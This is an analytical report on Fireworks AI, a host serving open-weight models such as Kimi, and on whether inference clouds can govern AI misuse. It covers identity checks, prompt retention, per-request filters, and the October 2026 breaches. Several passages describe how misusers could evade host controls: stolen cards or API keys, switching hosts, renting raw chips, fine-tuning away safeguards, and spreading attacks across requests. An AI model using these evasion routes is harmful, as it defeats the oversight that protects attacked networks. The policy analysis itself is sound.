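# Fireworks AI, the spread of open-weight models and AI governance

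## What Fireworks AI does and how hosting spreads open-weight models

Fireworks AI is an American company that runs AI models on rented data-centre chips and sells access to them over the internet. Former engineers from Meta's PyTorch team founded it in 2022, and one of them, Lin Qiao, leads it. (PyTorch is the software library researchers use to build most AI models.) Its business depends on open-weight models, which anyone may download and many of which now come from China. The largest of them need more hardware than most companies own, so companies pay Fireworks to run them.

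A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to a given text. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download and run. Open source is a stricter standard. It also requires the training code and information about the training data, which outsiders need to reproduce or audit the training, as Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on Chinese open weights and American industry, explains. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, and fine-tuning is training it further on new data to change how it behaves. Hosts measure and price both in tokens, units of text that are usually parts of words. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* puts an English token at three to four characters, so a million tokens is about as long as several long novels.

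Fireworks is an inference cloud, or host. It keeps models loaded on chips, and customers send in text and get text back. Other companies develop the models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese firm, trains the Kimi models and publishes their weights. A download site such as Hugging Face stores the weights and lets anyone download them, but they are useful only to people with hardware to run them. A cloud that rents bare chips supplies the machines, and the customer brings the model and the software. These roles overlap, since Moonshot also sells access to its own models and Fireworks also rents chips by the hour.

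Fireworks (2026) announced in July that it had raised $1.505 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion. It reported annualized revenue above $1 billion and traffic of more than 40 trillion tokens a day, up from 15 trillion a year earlier. By November it claimed more than 10,000 companies as customers. These are all the company's own figures. A billion dollars a year spread over 40 trillion tokens a day comes to about 7 cents per million tokens, while Fireworks lists fresh input to Kimi K3, one of its most expensive models, at $3.00 per million. Most of its traffic must therefore be much cheaper work, such as small models, repeated input at a discount, or jobs on chips that customers rent by the hour, so the token count is a poor guide to how much top-end AI the company hosts.

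Fireworks also said that 95% of the tokens it serves come from models that have been "specialized", or adapted to a customer's own data and tasks. *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence* (Dina, 2026) similarly describes Fireworks as running open models for other companies, then helping them tune those models. The company did not say how much adaptation a model needs to count as specialized. If the figure is even roughly right, Fireworks mostly serves private variants that the open models' developers never tested.

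### From published weights to an API call

Kimi K3 is a useful example of the process because several groups have described how they run it. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. It divides most of its network into 896 "experts" and routes each token through 16. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, since a host has to keep all the experts loaded in case the next token needs them.

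The host first copies the files and splits the model over many chips, because no single chip can hold it. Free software handles most of this work. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a serving program that could run the model at launch on NVIDIA and AMD chips. A second free program, SGLang, was ready the same day, although K3's design didn't fit most of the assumptions it was built on. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how its engineers adapted the program with Moonshot and NVIDIA. They released the result for free, so hosts don't have to repeat the work.

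The next step is to optimize how the model runs. Chips carry out a model's arithmetic through small programs called kernels, and rewriting these can make the same model run much faster on the same chips. LMSYS started at 44 tokens per second for a single user and reached 112 by merging kernels and cutting the time chips spend waiting for each other. It then reached about 423 by adding a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that K3 only has to check the guesses. A busy host will get only part of that last gain, because checking guesses uses computing capacity that other users' requests need. At 256 simultaneous chat requests, LMSYS got 68% more output by checking fewer guesses.

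Other companies also work on K3's weights. NVIDIA publishes its own compressed version on Hugging Face. Fireworks wrote custom kernels for the model and began selling access to it on the day of release. Fireworks claims up to four times the throughput of hosts that merely wrap vLLM, but doesn't name those hosts. It also says it tests each model against the developer's reference version, which is useful because careless compression can make a model worse without anyone noticing at first.

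The largest saving comes from batching, which means serving many customers' requests in one pass. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the relevant weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If thirty requests need the same weights, the chip can fetch them once for all thirty. K3 benefits from large batches more than most models do because it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so a batch needs 56 tokens in progress to average one per expert. A company running K3 only for its own staff would seldom have enough requests to fill such a batch, but a host with thousands of customers in different time zones can.

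Batching more users onto a chip slows the text each one receives. In *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X*, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, measured 1,622 tokens per second per AMD chip when each user got 50 per second. That works out to $0.26 per million tokens at the largest cloud companies' chip costs. The test used a coding workload, so the figure is not directly comparable to the price of output tokens alone.

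Hosts also avoid repeating work by caching input. A coding agent, for example, resends the same instructions and files with every step, and the host can reuse the results of processing them. For K3, Fireworks charges $3.00 per million fresh input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15.00 per million output tokens. Customers pay only for these tokens, according to Fireworks' *Serverless Pricing*, so a small variable cost replaces a large fixed one. To start, they need only an account, some prepaid credit and an API key.

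Instead of using the shared service, a customer can rent a dedicated deployment, where Fireworks runs a model on chips reserved for that customer. Fireworks bills for this by the second, at rates from $8.00 an hour for an H100 to $20.00 for a GB300 (both NVIDIA chips). Dedicated deployments suit heavy, steady traffic and models that the shared service does not offer, including ones the customer has trained. A third option, still in private preview, runs Fireworks' software on chips in the customer's own cloud account or data centre. Fireworks also offers fine-tuning, which for models above 300 billion parameters starts at $10 per million training tokens, using a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

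### What a job costs, and what running the model oneself would take

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) sells the model through its Foundry marketplace, with Fireworks serving it, at $2.05 per million input tokens and $10.35 per million output tokens. Moonshot itself charges $2 and $10, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026), from the rival American host Together AI, lists the same prices as Moonshot. A job with 1,000,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, roughly what it takes to read a large body of code and write a long report on it, would therefore cost about $3.09 through Foundry and $3.00 from Moonshot or Together AI. Compared with closed models, Willison notes, Kimi costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score on the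 Artificial Analysis index at the time, and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Model and seller | Input, per million | Output, per million | The job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fireworks through Microsoft | $2.05 | $10.35 | $3.09 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Together AI | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI (closed) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
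| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $6.00 |

If nine tenths of the input were cached, the first row would fall to about $1.42.

An open model is not always cheaper, since OpenAI matches the price. Fireworks also does not compete with Moonshot on price. The same is true of the older K3, for which SemiAnalysis gives Moonshot's own rates as $3 and $15, identical to Fireworks'. Some customers pay Fireworks extra for location and data handling. A guarantee that the work stays on machines in the United States adds 50% to the price of most models, which would bring this job on K3 to $6.75, more than Opus 5.5 costs.

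Price per token also differs from price per task. Fireworks compared K3 with Claude Opus 5, an earlier closed model, on 480 software tasks. K3 took more turns (an average of 55.6 against 37.9) and solved slightly fewer tasks (92.7% against 94.8%), but cost $0.52 per task against $1.05. Fireworks sells K3, so the comparison warrants some caution, though the company did publish K3's lower accuracy.

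Now suppose a company wants to run K3.1 Pro itself. The memory it needs is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Moonshot published K3 in a 4-bit format, or half a byte per parameter, and if K3.1 Pro uses the same format the sum is

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

The minimum number of chips needed is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip. That is 18 for the H100, which holds 80 gigabytes, and 5 for the newer B300, which holds 288 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for smaller models, the same weights would fill 70 H100s.

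These minimums leave little memory for anything except the weights. The model also has to store a working record of each conversation, which by LMSYS's figures takes about 27 kilobytes per token, or 27 gigabytes for one user who fills the million-token window. The simplest way of splitting the model across chips puts a full copy of that record on every chip. Eight B300s are a more realistic minimum, and LMSYS ran some of its K3 tests on eight chips with that much memory. At Fireworks' rates, eight B300s cost $120 an hour, or about $86,000 a month. To beat the price through Microsoft, the company would need to run about 39 jobs of the size above every hour, day and night.

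Fireworks reports that Moonshot recommends far more, at least 64 accelerators, and concludes that hosting K3 oneself "isn't practical for most engineering teams". Fireworks has an interest in that conclusion. The larger number is for serving many users quickly, and a group that wanted the model for one purpose could use fewer. Renting eight B300s for a working day costs $960. Few organizations can afford to own the hardware for a model like this, but many could rent it for a while, which matters for any plan to control such models through their hosts.

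### How far the models have spread

Seven of the twelve text and vision models featured on Fireworks' price list in early November came from Chinese developers: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, two versions of Zhipu's GLM 5.3, two of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and MiniMax M3. The American models included Meta's Muse Spark Open, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B and two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Fireworks added Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks. outages.live's *Fireworks AI* (2026) reproduces a 24 November status notice about trouble with Fireworks' American endpoint for that model, and outages.live has a similar notice from 23 November for Muse Spark Open.

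Fireworks is one of many companies that host open-weight models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) counts at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. The price tracker ModelIndex listed 26 providers of Kimi K3 on 5 October (*Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

There is less data on how much people use these models. In August, Huxiu repeated the claim that Chinese models have taken more than 30% of American companies' tokens every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%, but it didn't link to a dataset. The figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, and covers only OpenRouter's traffic. People use such a service to compare models and switch between them, often on price. The figure leaves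 out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Fireworks. It is decent evidence that cost-conscious American developers use Chinese models heavily, but not that Chinese models handle a third of American AI use.

In the same article, the venture capitalist Martin Casado estimates that 80% of the start-ups that pitch open-source AI to his firm, a16z, build on Chinese models. The figure covers only start-ups already committed to open models, but people too often cite it as a share of all start-ups.

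Hosts' offerings also depend on how good the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the best open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep to themselves, so the true lag is longer.

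Hosting adds almost nothing to that delay. Fireworks hosted K3 from the first day, and Microsoft announced the Fireworks-served K3.1 Pro six days after its weights appeared. A company with no chips of its own can now use a model about as good as the best closed model on sale three months earlier.

### How much of this is Fireworks' doing

If Fireworks dropped Kimi K3, its customers could get it from about 25 other hosts. Some are much cheaper. ModelIndex listed one host, Relace, at $0.652 for input and $13 for output, which would bring the job above to $1.95, against $4.50 for K3 at Fireworks. Switching is easy because most hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI made standard, so a customer only has to change the web address, the key and perhaps the model's name. Travis Rehl of Innovation Solutions, a customer Fireworks quotes, said his company tried several hosts side by side and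 picked Fireworks because it worked consistently. The company would evidently have used an open model even if it had picked another host.

Fireworks itself probably has almost no effect on who can use the unmodified model, although hosts as a group have a very large effect. The hosts are not quite interchangeable. One of the cheapest on ModelIndex's list took 58 seconds to begin an answer and then produced 7 tokens a second, which is too slow for any business to offer its customers.

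Fireworks' effect is probably larger where it does more than serve the published weights. A bank that will not send data to a Chinese company, and has nobody who can run a cluster, may use Kimi only because an American firm offers it with a contract and a promise not to store prompts. A company that has fine-tuned a model with Fireworks' training tools has more to rebuild if it leaves, and Fireworks says such models produce nearly all of its traffic. Together AI and others also sell fine-tuning, so even here, losing Fireworks might only delay customers by months and inconvenience them. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. Rivals also could not immediately find the spare chips needed to take on Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day.

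## Whether inference clouds are a useful point of control

A company that sells a closed model through its own API can watch for misuse, ban an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it loses those options for every copy that someone else runs, and people who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model has dangerous capabilities. But many people use such models through a hosting company, which can still refuse to serve those users.

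Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the open release less useful for misuse. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker looking for the best open model could have picked that one. Other developers may do less to limit misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and found that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

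AISI found that the best open models it tested trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 paper, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar estimate. By next summer, people will probably be able to use a downloaded model to do anything to a computer network that closed models can do today.

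### From renting chips to serving models

The idea of governing AI through the companies that supply computing power predates this problem. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government borrow a rule from banking. Companies that rent out AI chips would have to identify their largest customers, keep records, and report those that match a high-risk profile. The rule would apply above a threshold of total computation, which the government would revise as technology changed. A special office in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt it. Egan and Heim's main reason was that a cloud provider can cut off computing power at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall an exported chip. They later pointed out, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips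 via Infrastructure as a Service*, that cloud providers already measure each customer's use for billing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to four roles for compute providers: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. A securer protects models and data from theft. Fireworks would have to protect its customers' private model variants, data and API keys, but it has no reason to protect Kimi's weights, which anyone can download. As a record-keeper, it would retain information such as which account used which model, when, and for how many tokens, most of which it needs for billing anyway. Investigators could use those records to trace an attack to an account. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and whether their use matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it would suspend accounts or stop serving a model.

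Neither proposal was written for a company like Fireworks. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to ready-made models, as Fireworks' shared service does, but added that the four roles could help governments that wanted to regulate such services.

In one respect, the argument applies better to Fireworks than to a company that only rents out chips. Heim and colleagues judged that a compute provider could easily cut off an account but could not block a particular model, because it cannot tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Fireworks chooses and loads the models on its shared service itself, so it could quickly stop serving a particular one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

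The threshold is harder to carry over. Training a leading model takes so much computation that a cloud can pick out the few customers who might be doing it, but misusing a finished model takes very little. One of AISI's tests gives a model up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated corporate network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so a full run on K3 would need about

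2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about five million times more. A scheme that covers only the largest customers would miss this kind of misuse.

Control through hosts can work only if four things are true. Running the strongest open models must require hardware that most users rent. The hosts must be few, identifiable and within reach of the law. A host must be able to learn enough about its customers, or about what they do, to act. And a customer refused by one host must have trouble finding another.

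### Do users need to rent?

Most users of the largest open-weight models rely on inference clouds, since few own enough chips to run them. Kimi K3, for example, needs eight or more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason why this dependence might grow. A developer can improve a model by training it more, or users can get better answers by letting it compute for longer on each task. The developer pays for the training once and gives the benefit away with the weights, but users pay for the longer computation every time.

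Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, the initial stage of training. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷. Ord argues that if open models come to need that much inference, they become less valuable to their users and also less dangerous. Hosts would then matter more, because the weights would be of little use without many chips.

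The recent evidence on hacking does not fit this argument well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test. Anyone who downloads the new weights gets the benefit of that training for free. An attacker also needs far less inference than a business serving the public, so high inference costs limit how many people can use a model all day but do much less to stop someone who wants to use it for one job. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Neither model finished the attack, though GLM-5.2 typically got about a third of the way.

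Smaller models are another problem for control through inference clouds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, notes that developers keep fitting abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. The free program llama.cpp can fit a model with 7 billion parameters into an ordinary computer's memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Such a model has a four-hundredth of K3's parameters and is far less capable. But hosts can control access to a given level of ability only until a model that people can run at home reaches it.

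### Are the hosts few and within reach?

There are far fewer hosts than banks, which Heim and colleagues use as the model for their scheme. About 26 hosts sell Kimi K3. Hosts also advertise, so a regulator could find most of them within a few hours.

One country's law can't easily reach every inference provider. Moonshot, for example, sells access to Kimi from China. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since customers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Ansari points to decentralised networks such as Petals and Bittensor, which split a request among machines with different owners. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no outside company is involved.

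Somebody who rents eight chips and installs K3 on them may fall outside both kinds of control. A rule for inference hosts would miss them because no host is involved. The cloud that rents out the chips knows the customer, but the original scheme would focus on customers with tens of thousands of chips. The cloud could try to identify the work from hardware readings. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm means a report to a regulator, and that customers can make the task harder by disguising their work.

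Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, suggest that control over local use is concentrated at Hugging Face, the download site. They studied 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, along with company statements and developers' discussions. People run llama.cpp on their own machines, but most of the steps before that go through Hugging Face. Hugging Face engineers helped write the tools that convert weights for llama.cpp and the feature that loads them directly from the site. The company also hired llama.cpp's core team in February 2026.

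This might make the download site a better point of control than the hosts, at least for small models. But Lee and colleagues were worried about corporate power and did not test whether a download site could stop misuse. If Hugging Face removed a model, existing copies would still work and people could share them elsewhere. Anyone can also copy the software and continue developing it. A download site can do most in the first hours after a release, before the copies multiply, while a host can refuse a customer at any time.

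### Can a host learn enough to act?

Fireworks can know an account's name, payment details, internet address and choice of model. Heim and colleagues think identity checks are feasible if they are rigorous, but were considering a small number of very large customers. They also warn that customers can fake much of the information that clouds routinely collect. Ansari adds that an inference host handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software rather than people.

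Some customers are also resellers. When Microsoft sells Kimi and Fireworks runs it, Microsoft is probably better placed than Fireworks to know who the buyer is. A start-up that builds a chatbot on Fireworks may have a million users, and checking the start-up's identity does not reveal who they are.

A host can know a customer's real name without knowing the customer's purpose. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may send very similar requests. To tell them apart, a host would have to look at the content, and perhaps ask for proof that the customer has permission to test the network. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that privacy law in many places has not settled how far a host may go. Zero data retention, under which a host stores no prompts or outputs,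 also makes it harder to investigate misuse afterwards.

Hosts can impose their own checks on other companies' models. Google's cloud keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own practice. Ansari rated twenty similar mechanisms, from token counts to kill switches, and found that fifteen already had working technology at a major provider. The evidence came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so it shows what a host could build but not whether Fireworks has built it.

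Ansari also judged thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against one with the resources of a state. Hosts would therefore mostly catch unsophisticated misuse.

### Can a refused customer go elsewhere?

A customer whom Fireworks bans can currently switch to another provider by changing only a web address and an API key. If Fireworks alone introduced strict checks, it would lose some customers and protect hardly anyone.

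A rule covering every host in a country would help, especially if hosts could warn one another about customers they had banned. Cloud providers already exchange information to prevent fraud, according to Heim and colleagues, and Egan and Heim asked the government to explain how providers could share more without breaking competition law. Customers could still get round the rule by using foreign hosts or renting chips.

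In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organizations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, and agrees with that view.

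Even a control that some people evade can give defenders more time. AISI describes the months by which open models trail closed ones as preparation time for defenders, who can use the better closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. If every host in the United States and Europe checked buyers of the most capable new open models for three months after release, that would lengthen a lag of four to seven months by roughly half for anyone who could not get the model another way. Defenders might fix many weaknesses in that time.

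The value of checks on hosts depends on whom they would deter or delay. An experienced hacker can probably follow the instructions for installing a model on rented chips. Checks are most likely to stop people with little skill, who may also be the people a capable model helps most. They are therefore worth considering for models with serious hacking ability. The case for checking every customer of every open model is much weaker, since honest customers would bear nearly all the burden and some would move to hosts that American and European authorities cannot monitor.

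### Three customers

Someone who wants help breaking into a company's network but has no suitable hardware needs a host, and might open a Fireworks account with a stolen card. A check on the card might catch them, and an identity check would make them find a stolen identity as well. Fireworks can close the account within minutes if it becomes suspicious, but an attack costing $46 in tokens could be over before the card's owner notices the charge, and the same person could try another host the next day. Fraud warnings shared between hosts would help more here than anything Fireworks could do alone. Identity checks would not help if the person had stolen an honest customer's API key instead of a card.

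A company that fine-tunes a model and runs it on a dedicated deployment presents almost the opposite problem. Fireworks has a contract with the company and can easily find out who it is. The company would also need time to rebuild its work elsewhere, so it would take a threat to cut it off seriously. But Fireworks may not know what the tuned model can now do. Fine-tuning can remove a model's own safeguards, by accident or on purpose. Ansari points out that controls outside the model still work after this, including separate output filters, limits on use, and account suspension. Fireworks could also test the tuned model before serving it. But Fireworks says such models produce nearly all of its traffic, so testing them all thoroughly would be a large and expensive job. It would make more sense to test only those built on models that were already dangerous.

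A state agency with its own chips can download Kimi and run it without Fireworks. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms against a state running its own models, found none adequate and rated seventeen inadequate. The agency might still use a commercial host for convenience, perhaps through a front company, and a careful background check could expose that. But if the host refused service, the agency would just return to its own machines. Its ability to run the model depends on whether the developer publishes the weights and whether anyone sells it chips.

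### What the law asks of hosts

The EU AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing it. For Kimi, these duties would most naturally fall on Moonshot, which trained it.

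The Act's training threshold creates no duty for a company that only runs the finished model. In September 2026, Ansari compared the Act with Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary code and found that none of their thresholds addressed inference. The comparison does not cover every law that might apply to a host, or settle the position of a company that changes a model before serving it. Ansari cites legal work finding that the Act leaves responsibility for harms at that stage largely unresolved. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with hacking by open models.

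The United States moved toward regulating cloud providers with Executive Order 14110, which called for them to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for the identity checks in early 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty covered only training, so a foreign customer who just sent prompts to a finished model would not have triggered it.

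Legislators sometimes make intermediaries such as clouds responsible for what passes through their machines. Heim and colleagues note, for example, that laws against child sexual abuse material require compute providers to report it. But that duty covers material that is illegal for anyone to possess, whereas a request to find a flaw in software is usually lawful.

Caputo proposes that governments monitor inference computing along with other inputs to AI. Regulators could use the total computing at each host to see which hosts are large and how quickly they are growing. They could not use it to detect an attack, because a run of 100 million tokens is only 1/400,000 of the tokens Fireworks processes in a day.

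## What Fireworks AI forbids, what it can see and what it can enforce

Because the law requires so little of hosts, the rules on Fireworks' service come mostly from its own contract. Those rules do little unless Fireworks can detect when customers break them and stop those customers. Fireworks has given itself very broad power to cut customers off, but it has promised not to keep most of the evidence that would show when to do so. In October 2026 it also lost control of some of its own credentials.

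### The rules

Fireworks' terms of service forbid unlawful use, fraud or deception, and the promotion of hatred, violence or harm. They also forbid anything "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, lists similar clauses at 286 of 352 platforms. Fireworks' wording is probably standard for an online service rather than written with AI misuse in mind.

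Customers must also obey all applicable laws, according to the contract text that ConductAtlas reproduces. Breaking into someone else's network therefore violates the terms whether or not they mention hacking. But the wording is so broad that a company that tests its clients' security can't tell which tests are allowed, and outsiders can't judge whether Fireworks applies the rule consistently. OpenAI was more specific in the usage policies that took effect in October 2025, which named weapons development and malicious cyber activity among the prohibited uses.

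Fireworks may suspend or close an account with or without notice or cause, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas also notes that the terms have required individual arbitration of disputes since July 2026, although customers can opt out. On paper, then, Fireworks can immediately drop a customer it suspects, without proving a violation, and face little risk of a lawsuit.

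When Fireworks serves a Chinese model, Fireworks' terms may be the only contract that limits what people do with it. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, under a modified version of that licence, whose only added condition was that very large commercial products display the model's name. Neither licence limits the purposes for which people may use the model. Moonshot has terms for its own API, but Fireworks' customers never agreed to those. Somebody who uses such a model through Fireworks must obey the law and Fireworks' terms, plus Microsoft's if they buy it through Microsoft. If they run the same model on their own machines, only the law limits what they use it for.

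Other developers attach rules that follow the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable-use policy, and a company that builds a service on Llama must pass the licence on. Anthropic does something similar with its closed models. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Claude through Amazon to follow Anthropic's usage policy and its policy on supported countries. Anthropic can enforce its rules by withdrawing the model, whereas Meta can only end a user's licence. Meta would also first have to learn of the misuse, which may be difficult if the company hosting the model stores no prompts.

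Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) draws on a 2023 review of ten leading developers. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

### What Fireworks can see

By default, Fireworks keeps no copy of the prompts customers send to open models or of the models' answers. According to Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention*, the text stays in volatile memory while the model handles the request, and some of it stays for several minutes if the customer uses caching. Fireworks logs metadata, such as the number of tokens in each request. Customers can opt in to storage, and some services can't work without it. These include the Batch API, which processes a large set of requests as one job, and the Responses API, which can carry a conversation from one request to the next.

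Fireworks could still run an automatic filter over each prompt while it is in memory. The company neither promises nor rules out such a filter in its retention policy. A filter would catch some plainly harmful requests but would do much worse against an attack spread over hundreds of requests that each look like ordinary debugging. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks "may only become visible across multiple interactions". OpenAI's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers check each interaction separately. In August the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which it says strengthens safeguards across interactions without giving up zero retention.

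Fireworks gives zero retention by default to everyone who uses an open model in the ordinary way, including a person who opened the account with a stolen card. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. An OpenAI customer who wants zero retention has to apply for it and accept extra requirements.

Fireworks still has each customer's identity and payment details and a count of the tokens they use, but the count is a poor guide to misuse. Fireworks's 10,000 customers average about 4 billion tokens a day each, so an attack like the one in AISI's test would be 2.5% of the average customer's daily use. A few huge customers must pull that average up. The same attack would stand out more in a small new account, but so would a sudden rise in legitimate use by a start-up.

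Fireworks can see more when customers fine-tune models, because they may upload their training data. Fireworks covers this data separately from prompts in *Secure Training*, where it promises never to train its own or shared models on it and explains what it retains and how customers can delete it. Fireworks could search an uploaded dataset for examples that teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would be more useful than watching token counts. But according to Fireworks AI's security documentation, customers can permanently delete the data they store, so someone investigating months later may find nothing.

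### The October 2026 breaches

Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice in October. On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well models perform. Those settings held customers' API keys and other secrets. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the companies' statements and notes that Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

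On 23 October a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had its own security incident. The next day an intruder reached the machines through that provider and ran an unauthorized workload on them, which affected more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to the Chinese news site DoNews, and reported no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

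In a fuller notice on 9 November, Fireworks reported that the breaches had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had hired Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 to investigate.

The notice linked the attack to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this is Fireworks' own claim. The claim may also apply to only one of the two breaches. In Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the evidence ties the group to the early October breach, and Fireworks gives no information about who carried out the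 later one. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the later breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

Three customers have described how they were affected. Each traces its own incident to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

**Uber.** On 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, somebody used a service provider's compromised credentials to read Uber's data in the cloud. The provider told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report on Uber's notice. The notice did not name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. The data included images of driver's licences, names, addresses and dates of birth. State filings put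 the number of people affected at 149,346, according to Lilly (2026) in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*. Uber had built this cloud environment for its provider, and its alerts never went off, presumably because the credentials were valid. Uber said it had found no misuse of the data. Given these dates, a faster warning or change of credentials might have prevented the theft.

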